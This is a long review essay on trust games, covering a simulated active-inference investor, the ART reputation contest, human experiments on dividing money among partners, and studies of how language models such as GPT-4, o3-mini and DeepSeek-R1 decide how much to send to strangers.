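An exploiter is barely worth investing in when it is trusting, and a random partner is never worth investing in. The agent has some control over whether a partner is trusting, neutral or hostile, because this stance depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent invests nothing, a trusting partner has a 40% chance of turning hostile immediately. If it invests the maximum, a hostile partner has a 35% chance of becoming neutral in the next round and only a 5% chance of becoming trusting.

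The agent keeps a separate model of each partner, with a probability for every combination of type and stance. After each encounter, it updates only that partner's model. It starts with all four types equally likely and a neutral stance the most likely, so it first estimates a 57.5% chance that a partner will cooperate. That is below break-even, so an agent that looked only one round ahead would send nothing to anyone. This agent plans four rounds ahead using active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent scores its plans by how likely they are to bring outcomes it prefers and by how much they would reduce its uncertainty.

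**Confidence.** Shah and Pashea's addition is a measure of how far the agent should rely on each model. When a partner responds, the agent looks up the probability p that it had given to that response. The surprise is −ln p, and the signal that changes the agent's confidence is

α × ln(p / 0.5)

where α, here called the gain, sets how strongly the agent reacts. The signal is positive when the model did better than a coin toss. With α at 1, a repayment that the agent thought 90% likely gives +0.59, while a defection by the same partner gives −1.61. One betrayal by a trusted partner thus takes away nearly as much as three expected repayments add. The payoff doesn't enter the formula, so a partner who defects exactly as predicted raises confidence too. Confidence moves gradually, between half and twice a baseline level.

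**Choice.** For each partner, the agent scores all 1,296 possible sequences of four investments. It then adjusts each score:

adjusted score = partner's average + confidence × (score − partner's average)

If a plan scores one point above the average for that partner, a confidence of 2 increases the difference to two points, and a confidence of 0.5 reduces it to half a point. The agent then compares all 5,184 plans and chooses one, and is much more likely to choose a plan with a higher score. It carries out the first step of that plan and plans again in the next round.

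Over 30 runs of 200 rounds, the agent was more confident in partners whose behaviour it could predict. Confidence had a correlation of −0.660 with surprise, controlling for payoff and how often the agent had met the partner. Its correlation with payoff, controlling for surprise and number of meetings, was 0.094, which isn't distinguishable from zero. Because the formula computes confidence from surprise, the correlation with surprise is mainly a check that the mechanism still works when the agent chooses its own partners. Pooling the confidence signal across partners, while keeping beliefs about each partner separate, weakened this correlation to −0.454. With pooling, a surprise from one partner also lowered confidence in the others. The 95% intervals for −0.660 and −0.454 overlap, so the size of pooling's effect is uncertain.

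The confidence mechanism made the agent more decisive but hardly changed how often it chose each type of partner. With the mechanism, the agent picked cooperators in 29.6% of rounds, random partners in 24.0%, exploiters in 24.4% and reciprocators in 22.0%.

These shares are close to what picking partners at random would give. The agent also finished 200 rounds with an average of 2,003 units, barely more than the 2,000 it would have had by keeping its 10 units every round. A version that tracked confidence without using it made 1,967, though the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

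Part of the reason may be that, by default, a partner has a 5% chance of changing type each round, so much of what the agent learns soon goes out of date. Even with the confidence mechanism, the agent's probabilities were also about as spread out as an even choice among 980 plans. In other 200-round runs, where only one partner changed, on a schedule, the default agent made 2,244 units and concentrated its choices much more.

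The shares may also understate how well the agent told partners apart. An agent that is sure an exploiter will defect can pick that exploiter, invest nothing and keep its 10 units. Under partner choice, how often an investor picks a partner is a different measure from how much money that partner gets, and only the money shows concentration in the sense used for split allocations.

### Betrayal and return

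In the main betrayal test, one partner starts as an exploiter in a trusting stance and cooperates 70% of the time. At round 31 it turns hostile and cooperates only 10% of the time. Shah and Pashea found that the confidence the agent built up before the switch continued to influence its choices afterward, because the agent cannot infer that its confidence is out of date and loses it only as its predictions fail.

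Even so, the agent with the confidence mechanism earned 58 more units over the 120 rounds than one without it. That difference includes the 30 rounds before the switch, so it doesn't measure how much the delay reduced earnings.

The formula also implies that confidence will recover while the partner is still hostile. Once the agent has learned the new stance, a partner who defects 90% of the time is easier to predict than one who cooperated 70% of the time. On average, each response then adds more than four times as much to confidence as it did before the betrayal. High confidence in a partner model is therefore a poor guide to who deserves money, unless the agent also checks what the model predicts.

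Shah and Pashea compared settings using a harsher betrayal, in which a trusting cooperator became a hostile exploiter at round 81 of 200. Agents that started out confident and reacted strongly to surprises earned the most, 2,286 units on average, and agents that started out cautious and reacted weakly earned the least, 2,166. But earnings didn't rise steadily as agents reacted more strongly, and each average comes from only 20 runs.

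In another version, the partner became a trusting cooperator again at round 121. The default agent then chose that partner in 58% of the remaining rounds, and an agent without the confidence mechanism did so in 59%. Forgiveness seems to come from ordinary updating of beliefs about the partner, with the confidence mechanism adding little.

### Buying opinions from rivals

In each of these simulations, the same researchers wrote both the investor and its partners. Rival teams wrote the agents for the Agent Reputation and Trust testbed, a contest in which programs had to decide whether to trust each other. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) records three contests between 2006 and 2008.

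Each program ran an art appraisal business. Clients paid $100 per painting, and more accurate programs got more clients. A program appraised some periods of art more accurately than others and could buy a rival's opinion for $10, but the rival might lack expertise, take little care or lie. This is close to a trust game with several partners, since the buyer pays first and finds out later how accurate the opinion was.

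*The ART of IAM*, by Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, describes the program that won in 2006. It estimated how large each rival's errors were and updated the estimate whenever it learned a painting's true value, allowing for possible changes in the rival's behavior. It then weighted each opinion by the inverse of its error variance (the average squared error). For two sources with variances of 1 and 4, the weights are 80% and 20%, and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8.

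When an agent combines answers, the worse source still helps because independent errors partly cancel out. Each opinion cost $10, however, so the program stopped buying when another source would have reduced the expected variance by less than 15%. Money sent to an unreliable partner in a trust game doesn't have the benefit of cancelling errors, so dividing resources in proportion to reliability may be right for combining answers but wrong for investing.

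The program dealt with suspected cheats in two steps. If its estimate of the probability that a rival was cheating rose above 0.6, it ignored the rival's opinions but kept paying for them so it could find out if its suspicion was wrong. If the estimate rose above 0.95, it stopped dealing with that rival for good.

In the final, the program received 10,601 opinions from its most accurate rival and between 179 and 439 from each of the other three, so 92% came from one source. The program won by 28%. Its main source was easy to choose because that rival's mean squared error was about a fifteenth of the next best rival's, and two rivals supplied wildly wrong numbers. Only 7% of the runner-up's spending went on other programs' opinions, so relying on its own judgement was also a decent strategy. Teacy and colleagues also found that programs had sent more opinions than they were paid for. If buyers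 had paid for all of them, the program would have won by about 4%.

The contest mainly tested how well programs handle biased reports about third parties, but the winner never bought any. Each game had only five programs, so the winner could learn about its rivals quickly enough by dealing with them directly. The team won again the following year, by 50%. The University of Southampton quoted Teacy as suggesting that having more agents in each game gave the program more chances to find reliable ones.

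### What invented partners leave open

A learning rule can do well in a simulation because it suits the partners the researcher invented. Shah and Pashea's agent begins with the exact table of cooperation probabilities, so it only has to work out which known type of partner it is facing. A real investor may meet a partner who fits none of the types, or who behaves well because they expect a larger investment later. Shah and Pashea suggest replacing the scripted partners with ones that also reason about the agent. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* recommends testing trust models on real data as well as in simulations.

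How fast these programs learn is weak evidence about language models. Zheng and colleagues' players took about a million rounds to settle into stable behavior, whereas pairs of agents in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* play seven. A language model reads the rules and already has expectations from its training, while a Q-learner starts with an empty or random table and has to learn even that betrayal loses money.

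A simulation also can't show that people or language models use a particular rule. Zheng and colleagues offer Q-learning as a natural explanation of human trust, but many other rules would also make an investor stop sending after a betrayal. Telling these rules apart requires cases where they lead to different choices. If partner A repays in 8 of 10 rounds and then defaults again, the investor that Zheng and colleagues trained would withhold its money in the next round, because its table records only the last result. An investor that counts repayments and decides only by the average return would still send everything.

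## How people divide money among partners

Most people who have to divide money among strangers split it equally. This was by far the most common choice in the five-partner experiment of Alberti and colleagues. The 420 participants, mainly students in Germany, each divided about 15 units twice. Between the two divisions, they played a different game with the same five people for at least 30 rounds, so their partners were no longer strangers the second time.

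### Strangers and acquaintances

In the first division, 81% of investors split their endowment as equally as possible, and only 4 of the 420 gave everything to one partner.

In each round of the game in between, a player could propose links to any of the others, and a link formed if both players proposed it. Each direct link cost a player 90 points. A player earned 100 points for everyone they could reach, directly or through other people's links, so it was profitable to have a single link to someone who was paying for many. Players could see who was willing to share the cost of a link, but they got no direct evidence about who would repay an investment.

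Afterwards, 47% of investors still split equally and 13 people gave everything to one partner. Most of the others deviated only slightly from an equal split, giving a favoured partner 4 or 5 units instead of 3. They favoured people they had often linked with directly, and gave less to those they had reached only through others or who had often ended a round with no links. The effects were small. Each extra round of direct linking raised a partner's chance of receiving any given unit by about 0.18 percentage points. Over 30 rounds, this adds up to roughly 5 points, or 0.8 of a unit for an investor dividing 15 units.

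| | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who split as equally as possible | 81% | 47% |
| Investors who gave everything to one partner | 1% | 3% |
| Average return rate | 20% | 17% |
| Average earnings from splitting 15 units equally | 8.28 | 6.32 |
| Average earnings from giving all 15 to one partner | 9.96 | 8.92 |

According to the earnings figures in the 2020 paper by Alberti and colleagues, an investor with 15 units would have earned 20% more the first time and 41% more the second time by giving everything to one partner instead of splitting it equally. This advantage came from how partners responded to the amount they received. It didn't depend on picking a reliable partner, because the figures are averages over partners.

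In the 2024 version, Alberti and colleagues separate that response into two parts. Partners who received more were more likely to return something, as if they kept everything below some minimum. Among those who did return something, the share returned fell a little at first as the amount received grew, then levelled off. Concentrating the money therefore earned more because it raised the chance of being repaid at all. The earnings imply that partners who received 3 units, worth 9 after tripling, returned about 18% the first time, while a partner who received all 15 would have returned about 22%. The second time, the rates were 14% and 20%.

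Splitting the money equally was not necessarily a mistake. Partners stated in advance what they would return for every possible amount, and nobody learned the results until the end of the session, so investors had to guess that larger amounts would do better. Concentrating the money was also risky. Partners chose to return nothing in 26% of their decisions the first time, though they did so less often for large amounts. Someone who dislikes risk might well accept 1.68 units less on average to avoid ending with nothing.

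Choosing partners by how they had behaved in the linking game didn't help investors earn more. Alberti and colleagues used the returns that partners had stated before that game to calculate the earnings from both sets of divisions. The first divisions earned 8.42 units on average and the second 8.30, a difference that could easily be chance. Many investors began to treat their partners differently based on how those partners had behaved in the linking game, but that behavior didn't predict how much they returned.

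It may have been worthless only because partners couldn't see who had sent the money, and so couldn't favor people they had linked with. In an earlier experiment that Alberti and colleagues describe, Di Cagno and Sciubba (2010) let each investor choose a single partner, who knew who the investor was. Partners returned more when the trust game came after the linking game. Alberti and colleagues conclude that a relationship gives people a reason to repay a particular person, but is little guide to how honest they are in general. Trusting acquaintances may therefore be a good strategy as long as they know who is trusting them.

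Partners' return rates also fell between the two divisions, from 20% to 17%. Alberti and colleagues suspect that partners expected investors to have favorites by the second division and so saw an ordinary amount as less of a sign of trust.

### Partners who compare what they receive

Cassar and Rigdon had already found evidence for this kind of comparison in their game with one investor and two partners. They proposed that how a partner interprets an investment depends on what the investor sends the other partner. If an investor with $10 sends one partner $4, for example, the amount may look generous if the other gets $1 and grudging if the other gets $6. Their results generally supported this idea. The two partners were more trustworthy when players had information about both exchanges rather than only their own. In the reverse arrangement, with two investors and one partner, the extra information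 raised trust. Their earlier working paper, *Trust and Reciprocity in 2-node and 3-node Networks* (2008), described the general pattern that information increases cooperation on whichever side of the exchange has players competing with each other.

This complicates the benchmark calculated for partners A and B, which assumed that each repays at a fixed rate. With human partners, giving one the larger share may make that partner more reliable and might make the other less reliable. An investor who favors a partner and is then repaid well can't tell whether that partner was already reliable or became more reliable because of the larger share.

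The type of information seems to matter. Borzino, Fatas and Peterle (2016), in *In Gov We Trust*, had 108 people play 20 rounds in which two investors shared a partner and the multiplier was 4. Investors who saw only their own results sent 38% of their endowment on average. In a second version, investors also saw the average share that the partner had returned in the previous round, and they sent 35%. In a third, they learned after each round what share the partner had returned to the other investor, and they sent 44%. Neither kind of information made partners return more. (Every player also received a random, non-binding suggestion about how much to send or return, so these levels are hard to compare with those in other studies.)

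Showing investors a partner's record did not raise the average amount sent, but Borzino and colleagues found that it did affect individual investors' decisions. A record should raise trust in good partners and lower it in bad ones, and these effects can offset each other in an average over all partners.

### How closely trust follows returns

The meta-analysis by Duncan and colleagues is the broadest evidence on how people learn from a partner's repayments over many rounds. It combines 404 measurements from 68 studies with 8,285 people. Nearly all the measurements compare how much investors sent a partner in the first round with how much they sent the same partner in the last. The difference is in standard deviations, so a score of +0.5 means investors sent half a standard deviation more in the last round. A negative score means they learned to trust the partner less.

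The partner's return rate was by far the strongest influence on this score. In a model that also included the multiplier, the number of rounds, and the investors' age, sex and continent, raising the return rate by 10 percentage points raised the score by about 0.3. The only other detectable effect was the drop in sending to live partners. Longer games did not produce more learning. This may be because people do most of their adjusting early, but Duncan and colleagues couldn't check because they compared only the first and last rounds.

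They also fitted a simpler model to all 68 studies. For a partner with no prior reputation, or a neutral one, it gives

change in trust = −1.153 + 2.723 × return rate

The model predicts that trust falls by 1.15 standard deviations when a partner returns nothing and rises by 0.21 when a partner returns half. It predicts no change at a return rate of about 42%.

The model predicts a fall of about 0.25 when a partner returns one third, the break-even rate for a multiplier of 3. A partner who returns 42% pays back $1.27 for each dollar sent. If the model is right, people seem to want a clear profit to keep trusting a partner as much as they did at the start.

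I would be wary of reading much into the gap because the multipliers varied across the studies. An investor breaks even at 50% when the multiplier is 2 and at 25% when it is 4, so the 42% can't be compared with a single break-even rate. The data also include the endgame drops in sending to live partners. Trust can also fall with a profitable partner if the investor started high. An investor who opens with $8 and settles at $6 has a negative score but still sends most of the money.

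In 13 studies, a partner's return rate had less effect on trust when the partner had a bad reputation. Experimenters in these studies told investors about the partner's honesty or morals, or let them see the partner behave well or badly beforehand. Raising the return rate by 10 points raised the score by 0.33 for partners with a neutral reputation or none, but by only 0.12 for partners with a bad one. So a partner who returned half gained 0.54 standard deviations of trust with a neutral reputation and 0.23 with a bad one.

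At low return rates, trust also fell less when the partner had a bad reputation. This may be partly because investors who expect the worst send little from the start and so have little to cut. But low starting investments can't explain why good behavior earned less trust, since they leave more room to rise. Duncan and colleagues suggest that people avoid partners with a bad reputation and so fail to learn about them, as the short-sighted gambler does with untried options in the bandit problem. They also note that nearly all the return rates were 50% or less, so many partners with bad reputations behaved as investors expected.

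The reputation effect is fairly fragile. It did not appear when Duncan and colleagues looked at good and bad expectations of every kind across all 68 studies. In the eight studies that tested group membership, learning also did not differ detectably when the partner shared the investor's nationality, ethnic group or political camp. One statistical test indicated possible publication bias, so even the main effect of the return rate is less certain than one would expect from the number of participants.

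### Money for partners who rarely repay

People learn which partners are reliable, but they don't act on it as fully as they should by the benchmark. *Social versus nonsocial visual cues of trustworthiness uniquely influence trust related behavior* (Schotz, Lam and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with more than 450 students in total. Each student played 15 rounds with each of four scripted partners, one partner at a time, with a new $10 each round. Any money the student sent was multiplied by 4. Two partners returned half of what they received in 12 of the 15 rounds, and the other two did so in 3.

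| Partner | Average return on $1 | Average sent, experiment 1 | Average sent, experiment 2 | Best amount if the rate were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays in 80% of rounds | $1.60 | $5.63 | $5.26 | $10 |
| Repays in 20% of rounds | $0.40 | $3.16 | $2.22 | $0 |

The last column assumes an investor who cares only about the average payoff. Compared with that investor, people in the first experiment lost about $2.62 a round by sending too little to a good partner and $1.90 by sending money to a bad one.

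Caution could explain the first of these losses. A repaid dollar comes back as $2 in this game, so under the Kelly rule an investor whose total wealth is $10 would send $6 to a partner known to repay 80% of the time, and people sent nearly that much. But caution does not justify sending $3.16 to a partner who returns 40 cents on the dollar.

Investors spent some of that money finding out who was reliable. But an investor who sent a bad partner $5 in each of the first three rounds and nothing afterwards would have averaged only $1 per round over all 15. Poor memory may also have contributed. After the first experiment, participants estimated on average that the bad partners had repaid 39% of the time and the good ones 59%, when the true figures were 20% and 80%. But investors needed a partner to repay at least 50% of the time to break even, so even a 39% repayment rate would have lost them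 money.

Weak incentives are another possible reason. The first experiment was online, and earnings in the game did not affect what participants received. In the second, run in a laboratory, Schotz and colleagues promised a bonus that depended on performance, though everyone ultimately got the full $4. People sent bad partners about a dollar less than in the first experiment. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the bonus may not be the cause.

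The researchers also gave each partner a picture chosen to look trustworthy or untrustworthy. The pictures affected investment much less than repayment did. In the second experiment, people sent an average of 20 cents more per round to trustworthy-looking partners than to untrustworthy-looking ones, and $3.04 more to good repayers than to bad ones. In the first experiment, appearance made no detectable difference over the whole game.

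Averages over a whole game can't show whether people eventually stop trusting bad partners. *Who Deserves My Trust?* (Li, Meng and Ma, 2017) compared the first and last thirds of a much longer game. Twenty male students in China played 240 rounds with eight scripted partners, one per round. In each round, the student could keep 2 yuan or invest it. An investment grew to 10 yuan, and the partner then returned either 5 yuan or nothing. Four of the partners had an 80% chance of repaying, and the other four had a 20% chance.

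In the first third of the rounds, investors trusted the good partners 76.5% of the time and the bad ones 55.4%. By the last third, after about 20 earlier meetings with each partner, the figures were 86.9% and 27.1%. People still sometimes gave money to the bad partners, even though they got back an average of 1 yuan for every 2 they handed over.

These late figures are close to the partners' repayment rates of 80% and 20%. People may have been trusting each partner about as often as that partner repaid, which earns less than always trusting the good partners and never the bad ones. Or they may have been retesting the bad partners in case they had changed, which is reasonable for an investor who doesn't know that the partners are scripted. With eight faces to remember, they may also have mixed some up. The experiment by Li and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations.

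Both studies assigned one partner to each round, so people might be much stricter with bad partners if they had to divide a single endowment among partners.

### Betrayal aversion

People also seem to mind losing money to a person more than losing it to chance, which Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) called betrayal aversion. Someone with this aversion demands better odds from a human partner than from a random device with the same payoffs, because being betrayed hurts on top of losing the money.

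The effect on an investor can be large. Partner A returns either $1.50 on a dollar or nothing, so an investor breaks even if A's repayment probability is 2/3. If each dollar lost to betrayal feels as bad as losing $1.50, sending a dollar is worthwhile only if 1.5p − 0.5(1 − p) is greater than 1, where p is the chance of repayment. This raises the break-even point to 75%, which is A's estimated chance of repaying, so this investor would be indifferent between sending A money and keeping it.

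Schotz and colleagues found some support for betrayal aversion. They told some participants that their partners were people and others that they were computer programs, though the partners were scripted the same way in both cases. Those who thought they were playing against computers sent more, averaging $4.63 a round against $4.16 in the first experiment and $4.33 against $3.14 in the second. Generosity should lead people to send less to computers, since that money doesn't help anyone.

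The gap could also come from expectations. People who assume that computers are more likely to repay will send them more, even without any special dislike of betrayal. The first offers, which people made before seeing any returns, already differed by 63 cents in the first experiment and 74 cents in the second. If expectations alone explained the gap, it should have shrunk as people saw that both kinds of partner repaid equally often. Averaged over all rounds, the gap was a little smaller than at the start in the first experiment (47 cents) but larger in the second ($1.19). The comparison is imperfect because participants with supposedly human partners also had to wait for them to connect and respond.

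Betrayal aversion can explain why people send too little to good partners, but not why they keep sending money to bad ones, who betray them most often. It doesn't obviously explain equal splits either. If the hurt grows in proportion to the money lost, spreading it over five equally reliable partners doesn't change the expected hurt. If each betrayal hurts the same however little is at stake, five partners are worse than one. Betrayal aversion gives an investor a reason to spread the money only if one large betrayal feels worse than several small ones adding up to the same loss.

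## What language models send before they know a partner

An investor's prior determines how much it risks on a stranger and how much evidence it needs to tell good partners from bad ones. Suppose a partner returns either half of the tripled sum or nothing, and the investor cares only about the average payoff. An investor with prior counts of 9 repayments and 1 failure expects repayment nine times in ten and sends the full $10. If the partner never repays, the investor loses $40 over four rounds before its estimate falls below the break-even point of 2/3. With counts of 1 and 9, the investor would need to see 18 repayments in a row to raise its estimate above 2/3, but it would probably never see any because it sends nothing.

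The offer alone doesn't reveal the prior, because caution and generosity affect it too.

### One round with a stranger

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4, four earlier OpenAI models, and several sizes of the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna, all from 2022 and 2023. Each model answered as 53 different characters. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 of its $10, compared with about $6 for people in earlier experiments. The smallest Vicuna model sent the most, and a version of GPT-3.5 sent the least.

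GPT-4's first offer in the trust game was close to the human average of $6.00, but it sent nearly as much ($6.30) in a dictator game, where the partner could return nothing. People sent an average of $3.60 in that game. About 40% of what people sent in the trust game therefore depended on the chance of getting something back, compared with about 9% for GPT-4, so most of GPT-4's first offer seems to have been a gift.

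GPT-4's characters were also more willing to trust a person than to take a gamble with the same odds, which is the reverse of betrayal aversion. When the chance of a good outcome was 46%, 72% trusted the person and only 21% took the gamble. People in the study that Xie and colleagues used for comparison showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, as 54% trusted and 29% gambled.

The characters could have affected these results, since one with a kind background may send more. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now called Gemini) without assigning them characters. They typed the prompts into the public chat pages between November 2023 and January 2024, so these models are old too. The investor had 12 points and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. Each model played 600 to 700 single-round games and sent about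 half its points on average, which was not detectably different from what 82 women sent in an earlier experiment. The women's choices varied about twice as much as each model's.

Ou and colleagues asked each model to play 30 games against itself in one request. The model wrote both players' moves and could see its earlier games as it wrote the later ones, so these games provide less evidence than 30 independent games would.

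A model could also arrive at half without thinking about its partner. Half is the human average in trust games, according to meta-analysis figures cited in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026). Bin Tareaf also had open models play a public goods game, in which four players decide how much to put into a shared pot. In the first round, eight of the eleven models with complete data contributed close to the human average, and two of those averaged exactly half in every run. By round ten, none of the eleven was close to the human average. A humanlike first move is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep playing like a person.

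### When more rounds are coming

Learning and control give an investor more reason to send money at the start of a repeated game. Ou and colleagues found that people sent clearly more in the first round of a six-round game than in a single-round game. Claude also sent more, at over 60%. ChatGPT-4 and Bard stayed at about half, which was 24% and 21% less than people sent. Claude's increase disappeared when the researchers added a die roll that could end the game early, and they concluded that such adjustments were probably random.

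Xie and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion about GPT-4 in their own repeated game. They ran 16 pairs of GPT-4 and 16 of GPT-3.5, giving the two players in each pair different characters, and looked for three patterns common in human play:

| Pattern | GPT-4 pairs | GPT-3.5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The partner usually returns more than the investor sent | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| The share returned stays steady until the last round | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
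| The amounts don't fluctuate often | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

These patterns are a weak test, because an investor that ignored its partner and sent $6 every round could show all of them. Both players were also the same model, so neither may have given the other much reason to change its behavior.

*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) reports a harder test, in which models invested for ten rounds with a scripted partner. The partner returned the same share of the tripled sum every round, either none, half or all of it. The prompt included the number of rounds left, the partner's average return so far, and a statement that the partner would stay the same. It also described the model as a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant. The table shows the models' earnings as a share of what an investor who knew the partner's rule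 could have made.

| Model | Described as | Partner returns nothing | Partner returns half | Partner returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | Profit-maximizing | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| | Helpful | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| | Risk-seeking | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Profit-maximizing | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| | Helpful | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| | Risk-seeking | 57% | 99% | 98% |

An investor who never sends anything finishes with $100. That is the most anyone can make with a partner who returns nothing, but only 67% of the maximum with a partner who returns half and 33% with one who returns everything. When acting as profit-maximizers, OpenAI's o1-mini earned exactly these percentages and o3-mini came close, so both sent little or nothing even to the partner who returned everything. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, earned 83% of the maximum with the partner who returned half and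 70% with the one who returned everything.

Li and colleagues describe this as a collapse of trust in the newer GPT models, but it happened only under the profit instruction. When the prompt described o3-mini as a helpful assistant, it did at least as well as DeepSeek-R1 with every partner. When described as risk-seeking, it sent its whole endowment in all ten rounds to a partner who never returned anything. Changing one description in the prompt moved the model from almost no trust to complete trust, so these results are weak evidence of how trusting o3-mini is in general.

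The profit-maximizing models justified sending nothing by working backwards from a selfish partner's last move, as in the standard analysis of a single round. In excerpts from its reasoning, o3-mini called the exchange a "one-shot game", though the prompt specified ten rounds. Even an investor who expects a selfish partner should usually test that belief by sending $1 in the first round. If the partner keeps returning half, sending $10 in each of the other nine rounds earns an extra $45, so the test is worth making if the chance of meeting such a partner is more than about 2%.

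In one run, DeepSeek-R1 considered starting with a small amount. In another, it calculated that sending money is profitable if more than a third comes back, and it sent a stranger the full $10. This first offer relied partly on what it had learned in training about trust game experiments, where people return about a third to a half.

Some of the confusion may come from the prompt, which described the model as "randomly matched" with another person. DeepSeek-R1's output raised the possibility that it would face someone new each round. But clearer wording might not have helped, because o1-mini played much the same way when Li and colleagues varied what they told it about the partner and the number of rounds.

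Asking a model to reason before answering has had little effect on these offers. Xie and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4's average offer by two cents. Li and colleagues found that it changed how GPT-3.5 played but made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini or to the models that already reason by default.

### Drawing out a model's expectations

Asking a model directly what it expects from a stranger gives a single number, which may depend on how the question is put. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, use a method that feeds the model's answers back to it:

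1. Choose a starting return rate r, between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Simulate five past exchanges in which investors sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. After tripling, the partners hold $75 in total, and each of those dollars has probability r of going back to the investor.
3. Show the model these five exchanges, and ask what fraction the partner will return in a new one.
4. Use the answer as the new r, simulate five new exchanges, and repeat.

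The model sees only the latest five exchanges, so each answer combines that limited evidence with the model's prior expectations. Those exchanges were generated from its previous answer, so over many repetitions the starting value loses its influence and the answers come to reflect the model's prior expectations.

The formula for updating counts shows why. Suppose the model's prior has an average of m and carries as much weight as n observed dollars. Its next answer will then be, on average,

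(n × m + 75 × r) / (n + 75)

When m is 0.4 and n is 25, a chain that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.775 and then to 0.681, closing a quarter of the remaining gap to 0.4 at each step. A chain that starts at 0.1 rises towards 0.4 in the same way.

Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains of 30 steps for each of 20 models, and most settled within 20 steps. They compared the results with a meta-analysis of human trust games, in which partners returned 37.2% on average. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns, while the distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two peaks, which could reflect two different sorts of partner. The experiments ended in January 2026, so even the newest of these models is about a year old. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports that cooperation varies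 between companies and between generations of models.

Small differences in these expectations can matter a lot, because 37.2% is less than four percentage points above the break-even rate.

The GPT-4.1 result may not reflect humanlike trust. The human figures show what partners returned, which may differ from what investors expected. The prompt also asked the model to imagine being a behavioral economics researcher, so a model could do well by recalling the published average. Yan and colleagues found that the prior predicted what GPT-4.1 returned as a partner better than a uniform prior or the human one did, but they didn't test it against what GPT-4.1 sends as an investor.

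The spread of the answers is a less reliable guide to the prior than their average. In theory, the chains reproduce the whole prior only if the model draws each answer at random from its updated beliefs. The question can naturally be read as asking for a best guess. If the model answers that way, the average is still right, but the prior will look narrower than it is.

### Instructions, wording and training

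Telling a model what sort of player to be can change its first offer more than switching to another model does. Ou and colleagues asked each model to play as a selfish or an unselfish person. For comparison, they sorted the human participants by how much they had given in a dictator game.

| Share sent in a single round | Selfish | Unselfish |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | 49% | 66% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% |
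| Claude | 20% | 87% |
| People | About 49% | About 66% |

Selfish people still sent about half, perhaps because they hoped to profit. Claude and ChatGPT-4 came closer to refusing to invest when they played a selfish persona. Across all their games, Ou and colleagues found that the persona had 2 to 2.5 times as large an effect as the choice of model on the amounts sent and returned.

Direct orders have less predictable effects. Xie and colleagues found that most of their models sent less when told that they must not trust the other player, but only a few, including GPT-4, also sent more when told that they needed to trust that player.

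Rewording the game without changing its rules can also change the offer. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 versions of each of seven games and gave them to four small or older models. For each model, they fitted a formula linking its choices to the stakes under some wordings, and compared it with one fitted to a wording they had left out. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1, the gap averaged 0.525 for the trust game, level with the dictator game and larger than for the other five. It was 0.052 for a choice between lotteries. Asking the models to reason first reduced the trust game gap by only 8% on average, and increased it for one model. A first offer measured with a single prompt therefore poorly predicts what the same model will send under another.

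Training can also change how much a model sends to a stranger. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about why people use AI chatbots. One set described users who mostly wanted to help others, and another described users who mostly wanted to exploit others. When paired with a stranger who had no record, the copies trained on the helpful descriptions predicted more money back and sent more than the copies trained on the exploitative ones. Both kinds of copy sent more than the original model, however, so training on descriptions of exploitation didn't simply lower trust.

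The same training produced a different pattern in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Copies trained on the helpful descriptions sent a stranger $3.40 on average, the original model sent $2.30, and copies trained on the exploitative descriptions sent $1.10. But the copies trained on the exploitative descriptions predicted that they would get back $13.20 if they sent the full $10, slightly more than the $12.60 predicted by those trained on the helpful ones. Both predictions exceed $10, so by their own forecasts both groups should have sent everything.

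### What the model hears about the partner

When a model has no record of a partner's behavior, a description of the partner can affect how much it sends, even one unrelated to repayment. When Xie and colleagues specified the partner's gender, GPT-4 raised its average offer by 55 cents for a woman and lowered it by 21 cents for a man. Most of the models they tested also sent more to a human partner than to an AI one. The largest Vicuna model, for instance, sent 40 cents more than its usual amount to a human and 84 cents less to an AI agent.

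Yan and colleagues described the investor instead of the partner and asked GPT-4.1 how much the partner would return. It predicted about 18% for an investor who was neither warm nor competent, 20% for one who was only competent, 35% for one who was only warm, and 45% for one who was both. Warmth raised the predicted return much more than competence did. However, an investor choosing between partners might weigh the two traits differently.

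Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, varied the description of the person to be trusted. They asked models for advice on five decisions instead of using a trust game. The decisions included how much to lend a friend who was starting a business, how much to donate to a friend's nonprofit, and how long to leave a child with a babysitter. Each scenario had 144 descriptions, which combined high or low competence, benevolence and integrity with the person's age, gender and religion. The researchers ran every description 12 times on each of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 43,200 runs in total. About 1,000 people, 200 per scenario, answered the same questions.

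The models followed the descriptions more closely than people did. In the loan scenario, the correlation between the friend's perceived competence and the size of the loan was 0.36 to 0.61 for the models and 0.18 for people. Relying on a description is reasonable if it is accurate, but it also makes a model easier to mislead with a flattering description.

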